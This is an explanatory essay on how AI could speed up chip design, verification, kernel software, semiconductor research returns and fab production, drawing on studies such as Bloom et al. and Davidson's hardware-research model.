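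The companies that sell chip-design software are developing agents too, including Synopsys (AgentEngineer), Cadence and the start-up Cognichip. Their advertised time savings are sales claims, and a customer's success with an agent doesn't show how long the same team would have taken without it. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, October 2026) describes a plan to train a model to operate Synopsys's software. If it works, an agent could run many of the steps between a circuit description and a finished layout, which is much more of the project than rewriting multipliers.

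### Placement and analog circuits

When engineers lay out a chip, they try to keep the wires short, which saves power and lets signals arrive sooner. But if the parts are too close together, there isn't enough room for the wires between them. Large blocks called macros, many of them memories, are especially hard to place, and engineers have often spent weeks or months arranging them.

Google tried to automate this step several years before language models could design circuits. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature* in 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues trained a system by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. The system placed one macro at a time, and its score depended on estimated wire length and how crowded the layout was. Google reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts at least as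 good as those of its engineers, and that the company had used the method on a TPU.

Other researchers doubted that the method was better than existing software. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the parts that Google hadn't released and tested the method on public circuits. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found that it generally did worse than commercial software and usually did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. They also found that Google's method benefited from information in a starting layout produced by commercial software.

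Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training (in which the system first practises on other chip blocks), used far less computing power and stopped training too early. By then Google had named the method AlphaChip and said it had used it in three generations of TPU. For the newest, it reported wires about 6% shorter than in its engineers' layouts.

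AlphaChip's repeated use in TPUs is good evidence that it can produce layouts fit for a real product. But the critics mainly wanted to know whether it beats the best conventional software given the same time and computing power. A comparison with Google's engineers doesn't show this, and outsiders can't repeat Google's tests on its private designs. Jalapeño doesn't help settle the question either, because the savings OpenAI reported came from rewriting circuits, and Broadcom handled the silicon implementation.

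There is less evidence about analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. Even a digital chip needs them, for example to send data to other chips at high speed. Their design is harder to automate because small details of the layout change how they behave, and there is often no simple way to test whether a circuit is correct. Companies also keep most of their analog designs secret, so an AI has little to learn from.

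OpenAI's published gains all come from digital circuits. Jalapeño's high-speed links to other chips are on a separate piece of silicon. Broadcom specialises in circuits for such links, so it probably adapted these from earlier work. A company without such a partner would have to license these circuits or spend much longer designing them, even if AI wrote all its digital logic.

### Programming the new chip

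A new AI chip isn't much use until someone writes software for it. The most demanding part is writing kernels, the small programs that specify how the chip carries out each operation in a model. A kernel has to split the work among many cores and fetch data before the cores need it. Nvidia's customers can use kernels developed over many years, whereas OpenAI's team had to start from nothing.

OpenAI gave much of this work to Codex, its coding agent. Some of Jalapeño's kernels run to about 3,000 lines, and OpenAI automatically checks that they give correct results. According to Shan and colleagues, people were closely involved at first, but a more powerful internal version of Codex later worked with much less help. For example, when OpenAI prepared to test a DeepSeek model on Jalapeño, it had no kernels of its own for the model's attention method, so Codex wrote them without help from the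 company's kernel engineers.

With this help, OpenAI's engineers took two months to get three open-weight models, which anyone can download, running well on the chip. None of the three was in the original production plan. For selected parts of one model, the AI's kernels were 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' kernels. If those parts took up half the model's running time, the whole model would run 20–29% faster.

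After the first working versions, Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some operating points in less than two weeks. They watched OpenAI's engineers run the benchmark in the lab, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests also didn't include the long, many-step tasks typical of AI agents, and kernels that do well on short tests may do worse on those.

Even so, the evidence for a large speed-up is strongest in software. Nvidia's Rubin taped out a month before Jalapeño, yet Shan and colleagues thought Jalapeño's software had matured faster. They attributed this partly to OpenAI designing the hardware and software together. Jalapeño's designers wanted AI to be able to program it, so they made it easy to predict where data is and when different parts of the chip will exchange it. Codex can also run a kernel and measure its speed and accuracy, which gives it quick, clear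 feedback. OpenAI has a simulator whose results are within 5% of the real hardware's, so engineers can test an idea without using a chip.

This could change which chips are worth designing. Companies have stayed with Nvidia partly because so much software already exists for its hardware. If AI can write good software for an unfamiliar chip in weeks, a design that is better but harder to program is much more likely to succeed.

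### Why checking becomes the bottleneck

Writing circuits is a fairly small part of a chip project. Verification can take up to 70% of the total effort, and writing circuits faster adds to it because every new version needs checking. An agent might produce a hundred versions in the time an engineer needs for one.

Checking a design is easiest when a correct version already exists. If AI rewrites a multiplier, software can often prove that the old and new circuits give the same result for every possible input. This is probably one reason so many of the gains so far have been in arithmetic. A new memory system has no older version to compare against, so engineers must turn a written specification into tests, and may forget something. The models that left out performance counters in OpenAI's processor test broke no rule, but a customer who needed the counters would still consider the design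 faulty.

Using AI to write the tests doesn't entirely solve this. If one model writes both a circuit and its tests, the same misreading of the specification may appear in both, and the faulty circuit will pass. Companies often have separate teams write the design and the tests for this reason, and they could similarly use different AI models. But models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes.

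AI can still speed up a lot of verification. Agents can write tests, run them day and night and trace a failure to the line of code that caused it. They could also help mathematical proof tools handle larger circuits by dividing a proof into smaller steps. OpenAI says AI shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying Jalapeño. ServeTheHome reports that the team could make major changes until the day it froze the circuit description. OpenAI hasn't said how much time AI saved on verification alone. Verification was one of the areas where models struggled most in Pinckney and colleagues' 2025 test.

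Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In a hypothetical 24-month project, architecture and circuit writing take six months, then verification takes twelve and layout takes six. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, p is 0.25 and s is 10, so the project speeds up by a factor of only about 1.3. Even if that stage took no time, the project would still take 18 months.

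| What AI speeds up | Writing | Verification | Layout | Extra human review | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| Writing, 10 times | 0.6 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18.6 | 1.3 |
| Writing, 10 times; verification, 2 times | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| Everything, 10 times | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Everything, 10 times, then people review it | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

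These stages overlap in real projects, so the totals are only illustrative. The third case is close to the year Jalapeño took from concept to tape-out, but Broadcom's reuse of older circuits could have produced a similar schedule with less help from AI.

In the last case, AI does all the design work ten times faster, but people spend three months reviewing the result, which takes longer than everything else combined. Such a long review would be reasonable, because a serious mistake can mean paying for a new set of masks and waiting months for new chips. Companies would probably shorten the review once several AI-checked designs had come back from the fab without serious faults. But each result would take months to arrive, so companies might need a few years to trust even an AI that was reliable from the start.

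## If AI did all the research, how fast could chip technology improve?

Designing a chip in one year instead of three brings improvements to market sooner, but companies can make that gain only once. For chips to keep improving faster than before, researchers would have to find better transistors, materials, machines and architectures more quickly. AGI could do that research too. Economists have measured how much progress the industry got from extra research in the past. Based on their measurements, a much larger research workforce could speed up progress dramatically.

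### What 43 years of research bought

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared this progress with the research behind it. They assumed that transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, compounded continuously, which is equivalent to 41% compounded annually.

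Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the pay of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, the industry needed 18 times as much research in 2014 to keep up the pace of 1971. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

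This sounds discouraging for AGI, but the same figures also show how much the extra research achieved. Over 43 years, density doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort doubled only 4.2 times. Dividing one by the other gives the returns to research, usually written r:

r = 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5

Each doubling of research went with about five doublings of transistor density, compared with about 0.3 doublings of productivity in the US economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues conclude that returns diminish less in chips than in the other fields they studied. Improvements became much harder to find mainly because companies had already found so many.

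The estimate depends on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of adding it up, and each implies a different r.

| Research included | Increase in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18 times | 5.2 |
| Each firm's research, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8 times | 7.2 |
| Broader count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26 times | 4.6 |
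| Intel only | 347 times | 2.5 |

The Intel figure is probably too low. In 1971 Intel was a young company that did only 0.4% of the industry's research, so much of its later growth came from catching up with other firms. In the other three rows, r is between about 4.5 and 7.

Forethought uses a similar figure, about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of hardware research. The two estimates cover the same industry over overlapping periods, so they aren't independent, but they show that r was high for price as well as density.

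### What ten times the research would do

Bloom and colleagues describe the relationship with a simple equation. If A is the level of chip technology, then in any year:

growth rate of A = a × (research done that year) / A^β

Here a is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as technology advances. For chips, β is about 0.2. Adding up the growth over many years gives a formula that is easier to use:

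A ∝ S^r, where r = 1/β

S is all the research the industry has ever done. With r = 5, doubling S makes chips 2⁵, or 32, times better.

Suppose the industry has accumulated 100 units of research and adds 7 in a normal year. Chip technology then improves that year by a factor of 1.07⁵, or about 1.4, which matches the historical pace. Now suppose AGI raises annual research tenfold, to 70 units.

| Year after AGI | Accumulated research at year's end | Improvement during the year |
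|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 14 times |
| 2 | 240 | 5.6 times |
| 3 | 310 | 3.6 times |
| 4 | 380 | 2.8 times |

Chips would improve 80-fold in the first two years, which would have taken 13 years at the old pace. But the speedup would fade, because the 70 units of research added each year would be a shrinking share of the total. After about 13 years, each year's research would again add 7% to the total, and chips would again improve by a factor of 1.4 a year.

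Progress keeps accelerating only if the research workforce keeps growing. AGI could make it grow, because better chips can run more AI researchers. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to chip technology. Each doubling of accumulated research takes twice as much work as the one before. If r = 5, each doubling also makes chips 32 times better, so 32 times as many researchers work on the next doubling and finish it in a sixteenth of the time the previous one took. If r = 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

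Each doubling comes faster than the last if r is above 1, and progress slows down if r is below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to AI software and cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chips seem to have much higher returns, but a better chip design has to go through a fab before anyone can use it, while an AI company can use better software almost immediately.

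### Thinking is only part of research

Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of "researchers" by dividing research spending by a wage. That spending also paid for test wafers, measuring equipment and prototype machines, so when research effort doubled in the past, companies were buying more of these as well as more labor. AGI would multiply the thinking, but it wouldn't automatically provide more cleanrooms for testing ideas.

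If research output rises only with the square root of the thinking that goes into it, ten times the thinking produces 3.2 times the research, and the first-year improvement in the example falls from 14-fold to 2.7-fold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimentation and the industry can't run more experiments than it does now, the extra thinking achieves almost nothing, and chips keep improving by a factor of 1.4 a year.

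Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, the elasticity is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of thinking to experiments. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the shortage eventually limits progress however much thinking is added.

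The usual formula, with thinking and experiment given equal weight, is:

research = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × experiment^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity. The table applies the formula to the same example, with the number of experiments held at its old level. All amounts of research are relative to the amount before AGI.

| Elasticity | Research with 10 times the thinking | First-year chip improvement | Research with 1,000 times the thinking |
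|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 times | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 times | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 times | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 times | 1 |

The elasticity makes a moderate difference to the result with ten times the thinking, and almost entirely determines it with 1,000 times. At an elasticity of 0.5, research can never more than double, however many AIs work on it.

Thinking can replace some experiments in chip research. An AI could simulate a process step before trying it on a wafer, or search years of old measurements for patterns that nobody had time to look for. But if the simulator leaves out the chemical reaction that causes a fault, engineers will discover the fault only on a real wafer. The elasticity is therefore probably higher in architecture, where most tests run on computers, than in manufacturing.

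Companies could also run more experiments. With 1,000 times the thinking and an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of experiments would raise the yearly improvement from 1.9-fold to 3.4-fold. Test wafers would become much more valuable, so chipmakers would have good reason to give up some production to make them.

### Evidence from AI laboratories

The closest measurement of this elasticity comes from AI research, where experiments use computing power instead of wafers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the labs responded by using far more computing per employee, that would suggest computing and researchers can replace each other.

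The labs did respond in that way, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. But leading AI models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale needed much more computing in 2024 than in 2014. When Whitfill and Wu measured experiments by how many near-full-scale training runs a lab could afford, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

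The data can't show which result is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab spent a third as much computing on research as on training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The first result also depends on how they calculated the price of computing. Another method lowered it to 0.89, which is slightly on the complements side of the line.

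These results apply only partly to chips. Computing gets cheaper as chips improve, so the same budget buys more AI experiments. Test wafers don't get cheaper in the same way, which makes the chip industry's problem harder. The second way of measuring experiments also has a parallel in manufacturing, because testing an idea for the newest process node takes the newest machines and very expensive masks. But much of chip design already relies on simulation, and computing power is the right input to study for that work.

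In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is below 1 and the supply of experiments stays fixed, a growing AI workforce can't keep progress accelerating unless improvements get easier to find as technology advances. In chips, improvements have been getting harder to find. A high r doesn't help when experiments are the limit, because extra thinking stops producing extra research.

### How Davidson modelled hardware research

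In 2023 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. The model treats hardware research as a separate activity that AI gradually takes over. From past data, Davidson estimated that r for computing per dollar is about 5.

Extra spending takes effect slowly in this model. Cumulative spending on hardware research had been growing by only about 5% a year. Davidson guessed that annual spending would grow by 17% a year once companies and governments recognised how valuable AI could be. Because the industry has already done so much research, the cumulative total would still take about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year.

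Automation has a quicker effect. If AI takes over half of research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running a huge number of AIs on the automated half could multiply output by up to four again, making it eight times the original level. The remaining human tasks then prevent any further gain. Davidson's formula corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about two-thirds, so it already treats them as complements.

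Machines and equipment perform a fixed share of the tasks, and neither people nor AI can take over that share. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment could speed up hardware research by about 100 times, compared with about six times for the economy as a whole. Both figures are upper limits, since any real number of AIs would produce a smaller speedup.

The ceiling of 100 looks too high. If the elasticity between thinking and equipment is also about two-thirds, a ceiling of 100 implies that equipment accounts for only a tenth of hardware research. If equipment and other physical inputs account for 40%, the ceiling falls to about six. In the earlier example, six times the research would still improve chips about sixfold in the first year. A hundred times the research would improve them more than 30,000-fold, but that result is mostly a sign that the simple formula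 breaks down when research rises that much.

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median doubling time for computing per dollar was 2.7 years when AI was five years from being able to automate all cognitive tasks, 1.2 years when it was two years away, and 0.3 years when it was one year away. If the 0.3-year figure refers to chips that companies can buy, it is hard to reconcile with the time a fab needs to make a chip.

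If these medians applied to AGI in 2030, hardware progress would speed up noticeably before then. Price-performance was doubling roughly every 1.7 years in the data up to 2025, so a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2028 would be a clear change. If no such change appears, AI may be contributing less to hardware research than the model assumes, or companies may be slow to adopt it. The model ignores the lag between developing an AI and using it.

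### Where the 65% estimate comes from

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) later used Davidson's figure to estimate about a 65% chance that chip progress would keep accelerating once AI did the research. The estimate is for the chip technology feedback loop, in which better AI improves chips and the better chips make still better AI. It doesn't depend on AI improving its own software or on robots building more fabs.

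They started with an r of 5 for all research inputs, then reduced it to 3 on the assumption that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs. They doubled it to 6 because better chips let companies train more capable models as well as run more copies of them. Finally, they cut it to 4, since the easiest discoveries come first, and allowed for some further reduction because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits. They concluded that r would still be comfortably above 1.

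The step from 3 to 6 affects how strong the loop is, but it doesn't mean research improves chips twice as fast. For a given amount of additional thinking, 3 is the more relevant figure.

The step from 5 to 3 is more questionable. Multiplying r by thinking's share of the inputs is correct if the elasticity of substitution is 1. If it is lower, the returns to thinking start near 3 and fall as thinking becomes more plentiful, because the lack of experiments increasingly limits research. The loop could then stop accelerating long before chips reached any physical limit, unless companies also expanded their experiments. Davidson and colleagues recognise that bottlenecks outside thinking could weaken all their feedback loops at once.

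The 65% is a judgement about these uncertainties, and Davidson and colleagues describe their work as a rough research note. The estimate also leaves out human obstacles such as regulation, so they expect the overall chance of acceleration to be lower. The value of r does not measure how long each trip around the loop takes, so a loop with r = 4 could accelerate and still take years to produce a large change.

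Progress in other sectors could also speed up the feedback loop in chip research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve each other's tools and whose output pays for more research. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors was enough to produce explosive growth within six years. This makes it less important for AI to do every part of chip research, but the result depends on automation continuing to spread to the tasks that hold progress back.

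### Have the returns already fallen?

An r of 5 applies to the period from 1971 to 2014, when manufacturers could make transistors smaller, faster and cheaper at the same time. Since then, the densest chips have become only about 10% denser each year. If accumulated research kept growing by 7% a year, r for density would have fallen to about 1.4. Thinking's 60% share of that is about 0.8, which is below the level needed for acceleration.

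Density is no longer the best measure, though. Price-performance has grown by 32–49% a year, which gives an r between 4 and 6, assuming the same 7% growth in research. But the AI boom has probably made chip research grow faster. If accumulated research has been growing by 15% a year, r is only 2 to 3. A proper estimate would need figures for recent research spending on AI chips, including spending by suppliers.

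Gains in chip performance also now come more from design and less from manufacturing. According to *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), moving from a 12 nm process to a 3 nm one speeds up transformers, the type of model behind most modern AI, by at most 2.9 times, compared with the eight times that the classical version of Moore's law would predict. Specialised chips made at 12 nm can outperform general-purpose designs at 7 nm by 2.5 times when running models and 2.2 times when training them.

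This shift favours AGI because design needs fewer physical experiments than manufacturing. But the comparison is between specialised and general-purpose chips, and AI companies have already made most of the switch to specialised ones.

For 2030, an r of about 3 seems a safer assumption than 5. With that value, ten times the research in the original example would improve chips about fivefold in the first year, compared with 1.2-fold without AGI. If research rose only with the square root of thinking, chips would improve 1.8-fold, still faster than the industry managed during the best decades of Moore's law.

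### Would a million copies work like a million people?

There is also no historical record of what happens when the research workforce suddenly grows tenfold, because the chip industry took decades to expand that much. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work, and some have to wait for others' results. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and represent it by raising the amount of research done each year to a power, λ. Ten times as many researchers contribute ten times as much if λ is 1, but only 5.6 times as much if λ is 0.75.

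With this adjustment, r becomes λ/β, the form given in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). However, r alone isn't enough to forecast the effect of a sudden increase in research. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 and a λ of 0.75 with a β of 0.15 both give r = 5, and both fit steady historical growth equally well. But if research suddenly increases tenfold, the first pair gives the 14-fold improvement in the earlier example, while the second gives only about 5.5-fold.

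Bloom and colleagues used a λ of 1 for their main results and checked them with 0.75. They argued that duplication matters less when research grows gradually, but could well matter if companies tried to double their research in a single year. The arrival of AGI would be much more like a sudden doubling than gradual growth.

Even a λ of 0.75 may be too optimistic for very large numbers of AIs, since it still lets research speed up without limit as long as the workforce keeps growing. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only a limited number of researchers can do useful work at once. In his example, no number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements before they know what to try next.

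Better tools can raise this limit. An accurate factory simulator would let engineers test many changes at once, and better software for coordinating AI agents would let more of them work on one project. In Trammell's model, progress depends partly on how quickly these tools improve. If they improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, acceleration can take longer, or AGI may raise the rate of progress once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

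Copies of one AI could share knowledge more easily than human researchers can. According to Forethought, much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice, which makes it hard for AI to learn at first. But once one copy learned to tune a particular etching process, its developer could give every other copy the same knowledge. Companies wouldn't have to spend years training each new researcher, and the copies could read each other's complete experiment logs.

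The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. In a fab, a thousand copies might all favour the same wrong explanation for a fault and use up scarce test wafers checking it. Developers could reduce this problem by training AI researchers differently. Trammell expects AI teams could eventually become more varied in their thinking than human ones.

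## How long would a better design take to become working chips?

Nobody could use an AI workforce's improvements until a fab had made the chips and technicians had installed them. The wait depends on whether the improvement needs a new way of manufacturing. Forethought points out that a fab can often start making a new chip design without delay, because the design uses the fab's existing machines and process. A better lithography machine helps only after ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it.

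At present, a new design for an existing process takes one to two years to go from tape-out to large numbers of working chips. A new process takes five to seven years.

### From tape-out to volume production

AI helped speed up the design of Jalapeño, which is a good example of the shorter wait. The dates below come from OpenAI and from Shan and colleagues.

| Date | Stage | Months since tape-out |
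|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the lab | 6 |
| June 2026 | Samples run at the planned speed and power | 7 |
| August 2026 | Corrected version is in the fab | 9 |
| End of 2026 | First deployment planned | 13 |
| January 2027 | Reliability trials with data-centre partners due to end | 14 |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned output | about 24 |

The May date is inferred from Shan and colleagues' remark in late August that OpenAI had spent only three months testing real chips. OpenAI began hiring the design team about 16 months before tape-out, so the whole project will take about 40 months. Even if AI had designed the chip instantly, OpenAI would still have waited two years for most of its chips.

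Making the masks, processing the wafers and packaging the chips took the first six months. Light blurs as it passes through a lithography machine, so software must calculate distorted mask patterns that print the right shapes. Machines then write and inspect each mask, which probably takes about a month for a full set.

Processing the wafers takes longer. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a Semiconductor Engineering article from before 5 nm production, gives a rule of thumb of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, or 0.8 days in the best fabs. At 1 to 1.5 days per layer, a 3 nm wafer with roughly 70 layers would take 70 to 105 days. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as the typical time for a 2 nm wafer. Another month for packaging and basic tests brings the total close to Jalapeño's six months.

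Wafers spend most of that time waiting for machines. Fabs keep expensive machines busy, but a machine that is always busy has no time to catch up after a breakdown. INFICON's *Why and How Fabs Should Focus on CT Improvement* says fabs typically leave 15% of a machine's available time free for this reason. A textbook approximation shows the trade-off:

time at a step = processing time × (1 + V × u / (1 − u))

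Here u is the share of time the machine is busy, and V measures how irregular the work is. If V is 1 and the machine is busy 85% of the time, a wafer spends 6.7 times as long at the step as the processing takes. Running the machine 70% of the time would halve that time but cut the fab's output by 18%. Halving V would shorten the time by over 40% with no loss of output. AGI could do this by predicting breakdowns and scheduling wafers better.

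If the 6.7 figure applied to every step, a 105-day trip would include only about 16 days of processing. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, says it will process normal 2 nm wafers in 50 days and urgent ones in 15, partly by handling every wafer singly instead of in batches. It has yet to show this in mass production, which it plans to start in 2027. Urgent wafers delay all the others, so a fab can rush only a few. That is enough for test chips but not for an order of a million processors.

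### Testing the chips and making more of them

Bring-up means testing the first chips and getting software to run on them. AI has already sped this up for Jalapeño. With a good simulator, AGI could write nearly all the software before the chips arrived, leaving a few weeks of physical tests.

A corrected version of a chip usually has to go through the fab again. Jalapeño's first version is A0 and its second is B0. By convention, a new letter usually means that the transistor layers have changed, while a new number means that only the wiring has. Wiring changes are quicker because the fab can set aside wafers with finished transistors and add the new wiring later. Better verification before tape-out would save the most time here because it could make the second fab run unnecessary.

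B0 is also more energy-efficient than A0, so OpenAI had a reason to make it even if A0 was usable. If each trip took weeks instead of months, companies would probably make more versions and use some of the time saved to improve their chips.

The slowest stage for Jalapeño is the increase in production during 2027. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts. A two-rack system with 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips. With 60 chips on a wafer and a 70% yield, making them would take about 1,900 wafers. TSMC makes far more than that every month, so testing, memory supplies and preparing the data centres probably account for more of the wait for the first 100 megawatts than wafer production does.

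Nvidia was quicker with Rubin, which taped out in October 2025. Shan and colleagues reported that Rubin systems were starting to ship in late August 2026, about ten months later. Patel expects very high volumes in 2027. Nvidia has launched many chips and reserves manufacturing capacity well ahead, so its schedule suggests a first-time chip designer could save several months without any new technology.

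A company could save more time by ordering production wafers before it finished testing the samples. Suppose it orders a $100 million batch four months early. If the design works, having the chips sooner is worth an extra $300 million. If it doesn't, the company scraps the batch. The early order pays off on average if the chance of failure is below 75%. AGI would make computing more valuable, so companies would have more reason to take such risks. But if wafers were scarce, scrapping a batch would also mean losing the proven chips that the fab could have made instead.

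Reliability tests are hard to rush because some faults appear only as a chip ages. Engineers speed up ageing by running chips hot. For many kinds of wear, the standard formula is:

speed-up = e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the energy needed to set off the failure, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvins. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at 125°C age a chip as much as nine years at 55°C would. The same test is equivalent to only about 13 months at 85°C, and AI chips often run hot. Engineers can also raise the voltage to speed up aging, but too much heat or voltage causes failures that would never happen in normal use.

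AGI might shorten some tests by recognising early signs of wear. Companies could also accept shorter lifetimes, because a chip that will be obsolete in two years doesn't need to last ten. That argument is weaker during a shortage, when even old chips such as the H100 stay valuable.

### Why a new process takes years

TSMC's next major process is A14, which will follow its 2 nm process, N2. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing such a technology, building the capacity and ramping up production takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". Compared with N2, A14 will make chips 10–15% faster at the same power, or cut power use by 25–30% at the same speed, with nearly 20% higher density.

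Developers first look for materials and transistor shapes that work, then for a sequence of steps that makes billions of identical transistors. N2 was TSMC's first process with nanosheet transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. By April 2025, blocks of test memory made with N2 had an average yield above 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025) reported that volume production began in the last quarter of 2025, as TSMC had originally planned.

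Even then, large volumes were still some time away. In the second quarter of 2026, N2 brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for the 3 nm processes. One reason is that wafers started in one quarter may not leave the fab until the next. When TSMC started 3 nm production three or four months late, SemiAnalysis estimated that shipments would slip by about six months, because wafers also took longer to make on the new process.

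A14 is following a similar path. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that its transistors had reached over 85% of their target performance by April 2026 and nearly 90% by July. A14 is ahead of N2 at the same stage, and the yield of its test memory is also close to 90%. But TSMC plans trial production for 2027 and mass production for the second half of 2028.

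A process that makes test memory with a good yield may not be ready for AI chips, which are much larger. If defects land at random and a small block has a 90% yield, a chip with ten times the area has a yield of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Designers can make some faulty chips usable by including spare parts. Jalapeño, for example, can work with some of its cores switched off. AGI could design chips that tolerate more faults, so companies could start using a process before its yield was high.

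A chipmaker that knows which transistor to build must also learn to manufacture it with high yields. Like TSMC, Intel and Samsung have 2 nm processes with the gate on all sides of the transistor's channel, but Liang reports in *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* that their lower yields have left TSMC as the only outside supplier. An AGI working for Intel or Samsung would have to rediscover much of what TSMC has learned, unless TSMC shared its data.

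TSMC brings out a major new process about every three years, even though each one takes at least five to develop, because its teams work on several at once. With AGI, TSMC could start more projects. But they would compete for the same test equipment, and each depends partly on lessons from the one before.

New manufacturing machines can take even longer. According to Patel, ASML has been shipping EUV machines for roughly a decade, but chipmakers began mass production with them only around 2020. The early machines processed fewer wafers an hour and aligned layers less accurately. AGI could quickly improve the software that corrects alignment errors, but a brighter light source or a steadier stage would need new parts and long trials.

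Even a change in mask size can take years if several companies have to make it together. In September 2026, ASML, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to move from 6-inch to 12-inch masks for high-NA EUV machines (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). Only TSMC gave a schedule. The companies that write, inspect and carry masks will all need new equipment. AGI could help them agree on a design faster, but they would still have to build the equipment and test it together.

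### Why nobody can simulate yield yet

AGI could develop a process mostly on computers if a simulator could predict yield, the share of chips that work. The simulator would have to be very accurate, because a wafer of leading-edge chips goes through thousands of steps and small errors add up. If a chip has 1,000 critical steps and a 99.99% chance of surviving each one, about 90% of chips will work. If the chance is 99.95%, only about 61% will. To tell these two processes apart, a simulator would have to predict failure rates to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

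The steps also affect each other. A film that is slightly too thick may cause no trouble until an etching step weeks later fails to cut through it. With 1,000 steps, there are about 500,000 pairs that could interact, and some faults occur only when three or more things go wrong. Existing models cover many single steps well, but nobody has a model that accurately simulates a wafer through the full sequence.

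Some failures are too rare to show up in small trials. If a fault ruins one wafer in 1,000, a batch of 25 has only a 2.5% chance of including a ruined one. Engineers would need about 3,000 wafers for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Other problems begin only when a fab runs at full volume, for example because residue builds up inside a machine in constant use.

Data can also be missing, because fabs don't measure every wafer after every step and some defects lie under later layers where sensors can't detect them. The first sign of a defect may be a finished chip that fails an electrical test. An AI can suggest likely causes, but if no instrument recorded the fault when it happened, someone has to cut open the chip or run more wafers with extra measurements.

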